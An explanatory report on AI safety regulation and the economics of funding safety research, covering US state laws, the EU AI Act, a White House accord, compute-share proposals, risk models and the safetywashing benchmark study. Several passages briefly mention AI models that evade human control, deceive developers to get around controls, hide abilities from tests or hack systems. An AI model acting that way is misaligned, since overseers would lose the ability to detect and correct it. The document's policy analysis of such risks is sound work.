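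The largest difference is that sulphur dioxide emissions are much easier to measure than AI risk. A scrubber that removes 95 percent of sulphur dioxide instead of 90 percent halves the plant's emissions, and an instrument in the chimney can detect this within hours. If an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and new research halves that risk, the chance of seeing no catastrophe over ten years rises only from 99.0 to 99.5 percent. A regulator that watched for the whole decade would almost certainly see no catastrophe in either case, so it could not tell whether the research had worked. It also could not set up permits for AI risk like those for sulphur dioxide, because it would have no reliable way to count the units of risk.

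Some AI harms are frequent enough to measure. A regulator could, for example, count how often an AI agent deletes a customer's files by mistake and require developers to reduce the rate by 90 percent within five years. The regulator would not have to decide which research counted as safety research, and developers could choose their own methods. But developers already have a commercial reason to prevent such mistakes. The market most neglects rare catastrophes, and a regulator has no way to measure those.

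## AI laws that require evaluations, safety frameworks and audits

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that mostly require frontier developers to follow procedures and publish information, rather than setting direct limits on AI risk as the Clean Air Act does for exhaust.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares these laws with other bills and voluntary codes up to June 2026. The strictest American bills failed, while modest ones that resembled industry practice became law. Binding rules are therefore politically possible, at least in some states. But a law that mostly requires what companies already do will lead to little additional safety work.

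### Who has to comply, and from when

| Law | Whom it covers | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (duties for models with "systemic risk") | Providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or that the European AI Office designates | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
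| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

An operation is a single calculation, such as adding two numbers. The European threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it covers more models. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above the American threshold and about fifteen between the two thresholds. The true numbers are probably higher, because developers often keep their training compute secret.

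The three state laws also count the compute a developer uses to improve an existing model, and their reporting duties cover substantially modified models as well as new ones. This makes it harder for developers to avoid the rules by extending old models, as power companies did by extending old coal plants.

The penalties differ far more than the thresholds. At the rate Anthropic earned revenue in the first half of 2026, a $1 million penalty would equal about 16 minutes of revenue, while the European maximum, which is based on a full year's revenue, would be about $980 million.

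### California makes developers keep their own promises

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk (full text in GovBuddy, *SB 53*). The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evades human control.

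The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the developer sets and tests for danger thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it handles the risk that a model it uses internally will get around oversight. The law leaves the substance to the developer. Legislators added compulsory outside assessment to the bill in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, so a developer only has to describe its approach.

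Project E in the earlier example would test whether a model would evade human control, and it costs $10 million. California requires a developer's framework to address that risk, but the developer could comply by promising a basic $1 million test and running it.

Breaking a published promise is a violation, which gives the law more force than pure disclosure but also gives developers a reason to promise little. Suppose a developer promised to run E. Running the tests would leave it $6 million worse off, while the maximum penalty for a single violation is $1 million. Bad publicity might still deter it from skipping the tests, and a court might find several violations. The developer could also rewrite the framework if it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

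When a large developer releases a model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outsiders took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of "any assessment" of the risk from using its models internally. The law sets no minimum number of assessments.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. If an AI agent hacked a company and caused $200 million of damage without injuring anyone, the developer would normally not have to report it, unless the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls.

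### New York follows California, and Illinois adds an audit

New York's amended RAISE Act (*An Act to amend the general business law*, New York State Senate, 2026) drops the original ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk and copies most of California's law. According to CSIS, the state also removed mandatory outside evaluation and whistleblower protections.

New York's law is stricter than California's in a few ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and large developers must file a statement about their ownership and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements without new legislation.

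Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes its audit requirement as a first for a state AI law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and can see unredacted documents. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

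In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley calls this a move to independent verification. The auditor mainly verifies that the developer has followed the law and its own framework. If the framework commits the developer to 20 tests of a model's hacking ability before release, the auditor can check that the developer ran all 20. The law does not require the auditor to judge whether 20 tests were enough, or whether they would catch a model that hid its ability. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over safety, which could reveal problems that a list of completed tests would miss.

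### Europe orders the evaluation itself

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks it poses, report serious incidents, and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. The evaluation must include adversarial testing and use methods "reflecting the state of the art". The Act requires evaluation directly, while the state laws let a developer decide which evaluations its framework will contain. The Act does not specify who must carry out the evaluation, so a provider can use its own staff.

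The voluntary Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models details how providers can comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter commits signatories to outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find suitable experts. Companies complained that the commitment went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that developers should not "grade their own homework".

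Few people know how to test a model for deception, so the exception for a shortage of experts could make it easiest for signatories to avoid outside evaluation where it is most useful. Public money for training evaluators would make the exception harder to use.

Europe's Code also covers more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. It requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, so the $200 million hack that California's law probably doesn't cover could be reportable in Europe.

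### Which duties create demand for research?

| Duty | Where it applies | Kind of standard |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate models, including by adversarial testing | EU | Procedure |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | EU | Procedure, and partly result |
| Publish a safety framework | California, New York, Illinois | Disclosure |
| Follow that framework | California, New York, Illinois | Procedure, written by the developer |
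| Publish summaries of risk assessments | California, New York, Illinois | Disclosure |
| Report serious incidents | All four | Disclosure to officials |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Illinois | Procedure |
| Spend a minimum amount on safety | None | Input |
| Keep risk below a fixed level | None | Result |

Europe's "state of the art" requirement probably creates the most demand for new evaluations. If a university published a better test for hidden goals and other experts adopted it, providers might have to use it or an equally good one. Independent evaluators would then have a market for better tests, much as scrubber makers had a market for scrubbers after 1970. Providers might still avoid inventing tests that they could later have to pass.

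Illinois's law will create demand for auditors. They will check compliance, so much of their work will be reading records and interviewing staff. They may still need new methods, for example to confirm that a developer tested the same version of a model that it released.

None of the four laws requires alignment research, since a developer that finds a dangerous capability can restrict access to the model instead. But the laws can make alignment research more profitable. Suppose a developer's framework forbids the release of a model until it stops evading oversight in tests, and each day of delay costs the developer $10 million in sales. The developer would pay $50 million for research that brought the release forward by ten days. But it would prefer the quickest fix that passed the tests, and it could also save the money by rewriting the threshold.

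### What developers have changed so far

The California and New York legislatures stated in their laws that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. They justified the laws by saying that some developers did not give the public consistent and sufficient information. CSIS also cites a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which found that companies' frameworks largely matched the European Code. Many of the same companies, academics and campaigners had helped to shape both the Code and the American bills. A developer's practice may therefore match the law because legislators based the law on what developers were already doing.

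The clearest sign that developers have responded to these laws is still the run of new and updated safety frameworks they published before the American and European deadlines. That is evidence about what developers publish, and they have released too few staffing figures to show whether staffing has changed.

Some baseline data exist for testing. CSIS quotes the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, in which three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, gave the best company only 34 percent. Future ratings could rise either because companies tested more or because the new laws made them describe tests they already ran.

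The new laws had little to do with Anthropic's decision to limit its Mythos model to vetted organisations. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled the company to do so. California could have sought a penalty if Anthropic had promised in its framework to withhold such a model and then broken that promise, but no law required Anthropic to make the promise.

There is little evidence from enforcement yet. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in 2027. In California, only the attorney general can seek a penalty, and CSIS mentions none in its account of the period to June 2026. The state's emergency office must publish yearly incident summaries from 2027, but these will be aggregated and will not show which developer reported each incident.

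Economists would need several years of data from before and after each law took effect to find out whether the laws increased safety research. The most useful data would be the number and type of tests run on each model, the staff hours and compute those tests used, and payments to outside evaluators. Anyone can roughly count the tests from the documents that developers publish with new models, but the other data would have to come from company records.

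A comparison group is harder to find because too few frontier developers have revenue near $500 million to repeat the method of the British study of research credits. Illinois may offer a better comparison because its audit duty starts in 2028, two years after California's law. If developers corrected gaps in their testing records just before the first audits, the audits would be a likely cause.

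### Outdated rules, box-ticking, costs and weak regulators

Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He warned that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might become just as dangerous. A compulsory test could cause the same problem if developers learned to pass it while the real danger came from something it did not measure.

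The four laws do not prescribe particular tests, so their compute thresholds are the part that becomes outdated fastest. The European AI Office can designate a model below the threshold, and the Code can change without a new Act. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The drawback of this flexibility is that the laws cannot require a neglected test like E.

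Critics also worry about box-ticking, where a developer produces the right documents without becoming safer. The usual answer is to use outside auditors, and Illinois has sensible rules on their independence. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor and can hire a different one the next year, so an auditor that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient. Letting the state assign auditors would reduce this pressure, though the state would need enough competent auditors to choose from.

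A fair objection to requiring the same paperwork from every company is that fixed costs burden small companies more. If compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be 1 percent of revenue for a developer earning $500 million, but only about 0.015 percent for Anthropic at its 2026 rate. The state laws therefore exempt developers with revenue below $500 million from the framework and audit requirements. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish basic facts about their models and report incidents, but the main penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large developers.

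The exemption is reasonable for most start-ups, but it could leave out a small company with a dangerous model. California's legislature admitted that it might need another law for that case. Europe's compute threshold applies whatever the provider's revenue, so it risks burdening small companies whose models are not dangerous.

CSIS worries that duties on outside evaluators could discourage people from entering a young field. This concern is weaker in Illinois than CSIS suggests, because the state's law specifies what an auditor's report must contain but its penalties apply to the developer.

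The objection that regulators are weak is harder to answer. California and Illinois gave the work to their emergency management agencies, and none of the three state laws gives officials access to models for their own testing. New York's office can recover its costs from developers, which should help it hire technical staff. California and Illinois also protect employees who report serious dangers. An employee can tell officials that a developer skipped a test, which officials might never discover from the developer's published documents.

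### SB 813 lost its reward for verified developers

California considered using legal immunity as an incentive, instead of a tax credit or a penalty. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version of that bill would have given civil immunity for harms caused by an AI model if a private organisation had certified the model.

Immunity could have been worth more than a tax credit. If a developer faced a 1 percent chance each year of owing $5 billion in damages, immunity would save it an average of $50 million a year. A 25 percent credit on $100 million of safety research would save it $25 million. The state would have paid nothing for the immunity, but injured people would have lost their compensation. A certified developer would also have had less reason to prevent harms the certifier did not check for.

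Newsom signed a very different bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, grants no immunity and requires no one to undergo an audit. It says only that an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. In the same example, an audit that reduced the developer's chance of losing by a tenth would be worth $5 million a year. But an audit that found problems the developer then ignored might help the plaintiff.

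The signed law therefore gives verified developers little reward, though it may help create the audit market that Illinois needs. California has until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants must explain which benchmarks and methods they would use, and working groups will bring together safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. CIO Dive reports that a companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors. A California designation could help an auditor prove its competence to a developer that needs an Illinois audit.

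*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the bill's scheme as voluntary and the first in the nation. The claim that it is the first is doubtful, because CSIS had already reported that Virginia and Connecticut had enacted a similar model.

### The White House Accord and the threat of pre-emption

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee them all.

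As written, parts of the Accord go further than the state laws. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies will monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of models during training and ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. The promise about hacking is worded as a result standard, and none of the state laws contains one. The outside auditor will judge whether controls and monitoring work as intended, which could involve more technical testing than an Illinois compliance audit.

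Nobody can fine a company for breaking the Accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or single testing method. Illinois requires publication and limits financial ties between auditors and developers, but the Accord's quoted terms do neither. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. These meetings could spread useful findings that each company would otherwise keep to itself, or they could let the companies settle on tests that all of them already pass.

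The Accord follows an executive order from June that encourages developers to give the government access to advanced models before release. Early drafts set the period of pre-release access at 90 days, but the final order reduced it to 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The government kept the framework for these reviews confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), in a letter with other groups, objected that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. So a voluntary scheme can also favour big companies, even without the fixed costs of a binding one.

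The state laws may not last. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development and not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. The request, in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), mentions tax incentives for small businesses that adopt AI tools, but not for safety research. A bipartisan discussion draft from June would block state laws on AI development for three years and impose similar duties at the federal level.

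Congress does not appear to have passed either proposal by late October 2026, when Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) described the federal approach as voluntary. The Accord says that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Until then, state law is one way to make its promises binding. If a developer copies those promises into its California framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty when the developer breaks them. Pre-emption could remove that penalty even if the Accord remained unchanged.

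## A required share of compute for safety research

No AI law passed so far requires developers to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety research. Such a rule would be the most direct binding alternative to a tax credit. The closest thing to a trial of the idea is a voluntary promise OpenAI made in 2023.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it was dedicating 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to the effort (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). Less than a year later, both team leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team.

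For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never got close to 20 percent. It received a much smaller amount through the company's regular compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team still published some research, including a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but their account fits Leike's public complaint that his team was struggling for compute.

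Kahn doesn't report how much compute the team received. Kahn's article mentions 1 to 2 percent only as an example of how OpenAI might have spread the promised compute over time, so Arbel's figure must come from elsewhere.

The promise was hard to check because OpenAI never told the team how to calculate it. According to one of Kahn's sources, it could have meant 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost no compute in the first year and still been on schedule, so nobody could have proved before 2027 that it had broken the promise.

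The words "to date" also made the promise smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and its total doubled every six months, the promised 20 units would be 5 percent of the total after one year and about 1 percent after two. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" when it reported the pledge, so the pledge sounded like a share of everything OpenAI would secure over four years.

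It was also unclear whose work counted, because OpenAI wrote that it expected "many teams" to contribute and so could have included safety work outside Superalignment. When Superalignment closed, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, described an approach that relied more on testing models under development than on theories about how to make future models safe. Both are safety research, so a developer subject to a required share could shift from theory to testing without breaking the law.

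A law could avoid some of this confusion by requiring developers to devote a share of all the compute they use each quarter to safety research. It would still have to define safety research, and perhaps reserve part of the share for longer-term work.

### A third of research budgets, or two minimum shares

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called in the journal *Science* for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Anthropic estimated that safety research used 6 percent of its research compute in one week of 2026, so a one-third share of compute would have required more than five times as much. But budgets also pay for salaries and data, so a developer with many well-paid safety researchers and few chips for them would have a higher safety share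 by budget than by compute.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts the development of advanced AI, published *How to pace the US frontier*, on controlling when developers reach a given level of capability. Its proposals, which the group called tentative, include a minimum share of compute for customers, another for transparent safety research, limits on the model a developer can use for research, and a monthly ceiling on risk.

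If customers must get at least 45 percent of compute and safety research at least 20 percent, capability research can get at most 35 percent. With only the safety minimum, a developer could take all the extra compute for safety from customers and build more powerful models as quickly as before. Requiring the research to be "transparent" also matters, because outsiders who can see it can judge whether it counts as safety research.

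### How safety compute reduces risk in Gan's model

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, wrote two papers in late 2026 that estimate the effects of such rules under a set of assumptions. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* models a single developer that initially uses 45 percent of its compute to serve customers, 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety research.

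The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses the best human experts in every field. The developer's compute doubles every six months, and better models speed up its research, so the period lasts 18 months. Throughout, people risk permanently losing control of AI. The risk grows with capability, and three quarters of it falls in roughly the last three months.

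Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. Compared with learning at a 5 percent safety share, the speed of learning is:

½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Half of the original learning comes from sources that need no dedicated compute, such as studying models already in use. The other half depends on safety compute, with diminishing returns. Raising the safety share from 5 to 20 percent doubles this second half, so total learning becomes 1.5 times as fast.

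The model multiplies the danger at any moment by e^(−S), where S is the knowledge the developer has accumulated by then. A year of learning at a 5 percent share gives an S of about 1.03 and reduces later danger by 64 percent, while a year at 20 percent gives about 1.55 and reduces it by 79 percent.

Gan then asks how much safety research the developer should do if customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the value they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months of service. In the table, all the extra safety compute comes from the customers' share, and capability research stays at 50 percent.

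| Safety's share of compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 25.8% for about the first 12 months, then 5% | 52% |
| Over a third at first, falling in steps to 5% by about month 15 | 51% |

Using safety compute early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the original risk is lower. Knowledge gained early protects against almost all of the later danger. Early use also takes less away from customers, because the developer has fewer chips and weaker models at that stage.

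A law with one permanent share would be simpler but less effective. Changing the share once would recover most of the lost effectiveness, but the regulator would have to recognise when the takeoff period had started and when the share could safely fall. Cutting safety research to 5 percent of compute just before the most dangerous months would also be hard to defend in public.

These probabilities rest on judgments about scenarios, not estimates. The 75 percent and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan assumed the starting shares. The same example supposes that a stricter safety regime would cut the risk to 40 percent. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research to match the 40 percent figure. Gan therefore assumes from the start that time spent on safety research is very effective.

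If safety research were a quarter as productive as the main case assumes, a steady share of 14.5 percent would reduce the probability of catastrophe only from 97.9 to 96.8 percent. The main case also assumes that lessons from early models work just as well on much stronger ones. If those lessons lose some of their value, early spending is less attractive.

### Taking compute from customers or from capability research

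The developer could instead take the extra safety compute from capability research. Each percentage point moved this way delays the end of the takeoff period by 0.11 months, or about three days. Safety researchers then have more time before each stronger model arrives, but people are also exposed to existing models for longer. In the main case, with safety at 14.8 percent, a further point taken from capability research reduces danger 25 percent more than a point taken from customers.

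But the delay still harms customers, because they wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research no longer needs once the takeoff period ends. If all that compute can go to customers, their share rises to 95 percent, and they lose less overall when the safety compute comes from their share during the takeoff period. If their share stays at 45 percent, they lose less when it comes from capability research. The two options are equal for customers if their later share is 63.5 percent.

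Capability research should also contribute when the government wants a lot more safety research, because each further cut to the compute that serves customers hurts them more than the last. It should also contribute when it already uses more than 64 percent of compute, since losing one percentage point then slows it very little. Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* concludes that, on those accounts, capability research should give up the compute for safety research.

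The 73 percent figure includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so capability research could be below the threshold. The shares also change quickly. Anthropic's figure for 2025 was at least 62 percent. OpenAI spent about three quarters of its compute budget on research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. A law that specified where the compute had to come from could be out of date within a year.

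### Competing developers may speed up

A law that set only the safety share would let developers decide which other uses of compute to cut. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, examines this choice with three developers competing for commercial leadership. A developer that finishes earlier is more likely to win. A catastrophe caused by any of them ruins all three, but each developer considers only the danger to itself. The law fixes the safety share, each developer chooses how much compute to use for capability research, and the rest serves customers.

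| Required safety share | Capability share each developer chooses | Risk if they race | Risk if they coordinate their speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Requiring every developer to use 25 percent of its compute for safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe by about 21 percentage points. The probability would fall further, to about 46 percent by the model's equations, if developers kept capability research at half of their compute. Instead, they speed up capability research because safer AI models make speed less risky, while winning is worth as much as before.

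This response is probably stronger in the model than it would be in practice. With 25 percent of compute in safety research and 75 percent in capability research, none is left to serve customers. Gan leaves customer revenue out of the developers' goals, but a real developer needs that revenue to buy chips and could hardly give it up to move faster.

The 4.1 percent also depends on an extreme slowdown. With the safety share at 5 percent, coordinated developers would put only 0.06 percent of their compute into capability research, and the takeoff period would last 69 months instead of 18. If the delay were capped at 12 months, the probability of catastrophe would be 47 percent. A coordinated one-year delay would therefore reduce risk only slightly more than a 25 percent safety share without coordination. Coordination has a large advantage only if governments can hold back every developer for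 years.

That would be difficult for one country, because its law might not bind foreign developers. In Gan's model, if only one developer slows to the coordinated pace, its two rivals reduce capability research only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk is still 57 percent. The White House Accord would not solve the problem either, because it sets neither a safety share nor a limit on speed. The model's numbers come from the same scenario judgments as before, plus assumptions about the size of the commercial prize and how much finishing early helps a developer win it.

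### Who could check the share?

A regulator would need to know a developer's total compute use and how much of it went to safety. The total is easier to verify. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* cites Sastry and colleagues, who describe compute as detectable and quantifiable, and Shavit, who proposes monitoring chips to enforce rules on large training runs. It also cites Heim and colleagues, who find that cloud providers can tell whether a job is training a model or running a finished one (inference).

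Separating training from inference does not separate safety from capability research. Developers use inference both to test whether a model would evade human control and to answer customers' questions, and they use training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests as well as to write better code. A cloud provider could confirm a developer's total compute and perhaps how much of it was training, but not how much went to safety research.

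To measure how much compute a developer uses for safety research, a regulator would have to start with the developer's own labels. A law could require staff to label each computing job as safety research or other work before it runs. An independent auditor could then examine the code and results from a random sample of jobs, as with a claim for a tax credit. Cloud companies could supply the developer's total compute use, but some, such as Google, also develop AI and should not judge their rivals' research.

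The auditor's job would depend on which total the law uses to calculate the share. Suppose the law requires developers to spend a third of their research compute on safety. A developer with $5.5 billion of research compute would need to spend about $1.83 billion of it on safety. If it relabels $1 billion of capability research as product development, its research total falls to $4.5 billion and the requirement falls to $1.5 billion. The auditor would therefore have to check the jobs labelled as product development as well as those labelled as safety. Basing the requirement on all compute would remove this loophole, because product development would count towards the total.

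State law could also penalise a large developer for breaking a voluntary promise in its safety framework to use a share of its compute for safety research, but a promise as vague as OpenAI's would be hard to enforce.

Even honestly labeled safety research can make models more capable. Gan tests a case in which each unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability compute does. Customers then lose less from a higher safety share, because better models arrive sooner. A regulator who knew this could require more safety research for the same loss of service. In the main case, a regulator who sets a fixed share without knowing how much safety research advances capability can leave the probability of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary. The regulator has less need to know how productive safety research is, because that has almost no effect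 on the best share, though it greatly affects how much the share achieves.

### A required share compared with a credit

If a developer spends $10 billion a year on compute, including $500 million on safety, a law requiring 20 percent of compute to go to safety would make it move another $1.5 billion of compute to safety. The government would pay only for enforcement.

A credit could produce the same increase, but it would be expensive for the government. If safety spending rises by 1 percent for each 1 percent fall in its price, the credit would have to cover 75 percent of the cost, or $1.5 billion a year. If developers are twice as responsive, a 50 percent credit would be enough, at $1 billion a year.

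The required share moves that cost to the developer, and the cost may be larger than the price of the compute. In the earlier example, an hour of compute costs $2 and is worth $4 to the developer in capability research. If that hour is worth only $1 to the developer in safety research, moving it there loses $3 in value. Moving $1.5 billion of compute, or 750 million hours, would therefore lose the developer $2.25 billion in value. Shareholders would bear some of that loss, and customers might pay higher prices or wait longer for better models.

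If the developer complies honestly, three quarters of its $2 billion of safety compute is new. A rival that already spent 20 percent of its compute on safety would add none, but the rule would cost the government nothing. A credit on all safety spending would pay that rival for research it already did. The required amount also grows with the developer's total compute, so safety compute cannot fall behind as it could under a credit based on the previous year's spending.

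The main weakness of a required share is that it gives developers a stronger reason than a credit does to relabel existing work as safety research. A developer that called $1 billion of existing capability compute "safety" would gain $250 million from a 25 percent credit. Under the required share, it would avoid moving 500 million hours of compute, which would have cost it $1.5 billion. The relabelling would also reduce new safety compute from $1.5 billion to $500 million. So a required share needs better auditing than a credit, and penalties large enough to outweigh the savings from cheating.

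A developer could also meet the requirement without mislabelling anything, by running the same automated safety test millions of times overnight, when fewer customers are using its chips. This would need hardly any researchers and might teach the developer nothing new, but an auditor who checked the labels would find them all correct. The repeated tests would count as much toward the required share as a difficult experiment on deception that used the same amount of compute. A 25 percent credit gives the developer no reason to run useless tests, because it would still pay three quarters of their cost.

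## Can safety output be measured? The safetywashing study and later evidence

A government could avoid rewarding useless tests by basing a tax credit or standard on the reduction in risk that research produces (its safety output) instead of on spending. It would need a measure that improves when a model becomes safer, not just when it becomes more capable. The obvious candidates are safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers.

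### Separating safety from capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything besides general ability. They use the term "safetywashing" to mean presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

The safetywashing study first gave each model a capability score. It collected the results of 26 chat models, including Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. It then used principal component analysis to combine each model's 12 results into the single number that best separated the models from one another. This number accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the results.

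The study then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means that the rankings are identical, zero that they are unrelated, and minus 100 percent that one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
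|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats people of different ages, genders and races alike | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to get around its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
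| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The average correlation between capability benchmarks was 67.5 percent. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore correlated with general capability at least as strongly as ordinary capability tests did. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability.

That proportion depends on the choice of benchmarks, so the individual results are more useful than the overall "half". For example, "Safetywashing" included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, because researchers had used it in experiments on supervising models stronger than their supervisors. GPQA had a correlation of 77.7 percent, which is unsurprising for a science exam.

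Even the choice of formula can change what a benchmark measures. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while another, RMS calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1 percent. The Brier score combines calibration error with a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. A law that rewarded "calibration" could therefore reward accuracy if officials chose the Brier score to measure it.

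### Paying for a score that would have risen anyway

A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. A model with fewer misconceptions is safer to consult about a medicine, even if it improved only because its developer made it larger. Researchers can also use the benchmark to compare two training methods on the same model, since both start from the same level of capability.

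But it is a poor basis for paying for extra safety effort. Suppose a government pays $1 million for each point a developer gains on a benchmark like TruthfulQA. The developer's next model would score 15 points higher just because it is larger, and safety research adds another 3. The government pays $18 million, of which $15 million pays for an upgrade the developer had already planned. If the government instead required a gain of 10 points, the developer could comply without any safety research.

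A strong negative correlation causes a different problem. The weakest models know least about biological weapons, so they get the best WMDP scores. A payment based on the raw score would go to developers of weak models, even if they had done nothing to remove dangerous knowledge.

The government could pay only for the difference between a model's score and the typical score of equally capable models. In the first example, that would be the 3 points from safety research. But a developer could then gain by making its model do badly on the capability tests, which would lower the safety score expected of it. Researchers may also stop making the adjustment. Ren and colleagues report that early work on handling corrupted inputs controlled for capability, but later work gradually returned to measures that did not. They prefer benchmarks designed to exclude capability, and want researchers to report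 every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability.

A low correlation is not enough either. A random number generator would have no correlation with capability, and would say nothing about safety.

### What later studies confirmed and changed

The models in the 2024 study are now old, but *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) partly confirms its result. The newer study used 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability rankings than to one another, although for privacy and unsafe behaviour the relationship was negative. The findings held for models released both before and after October 2024.

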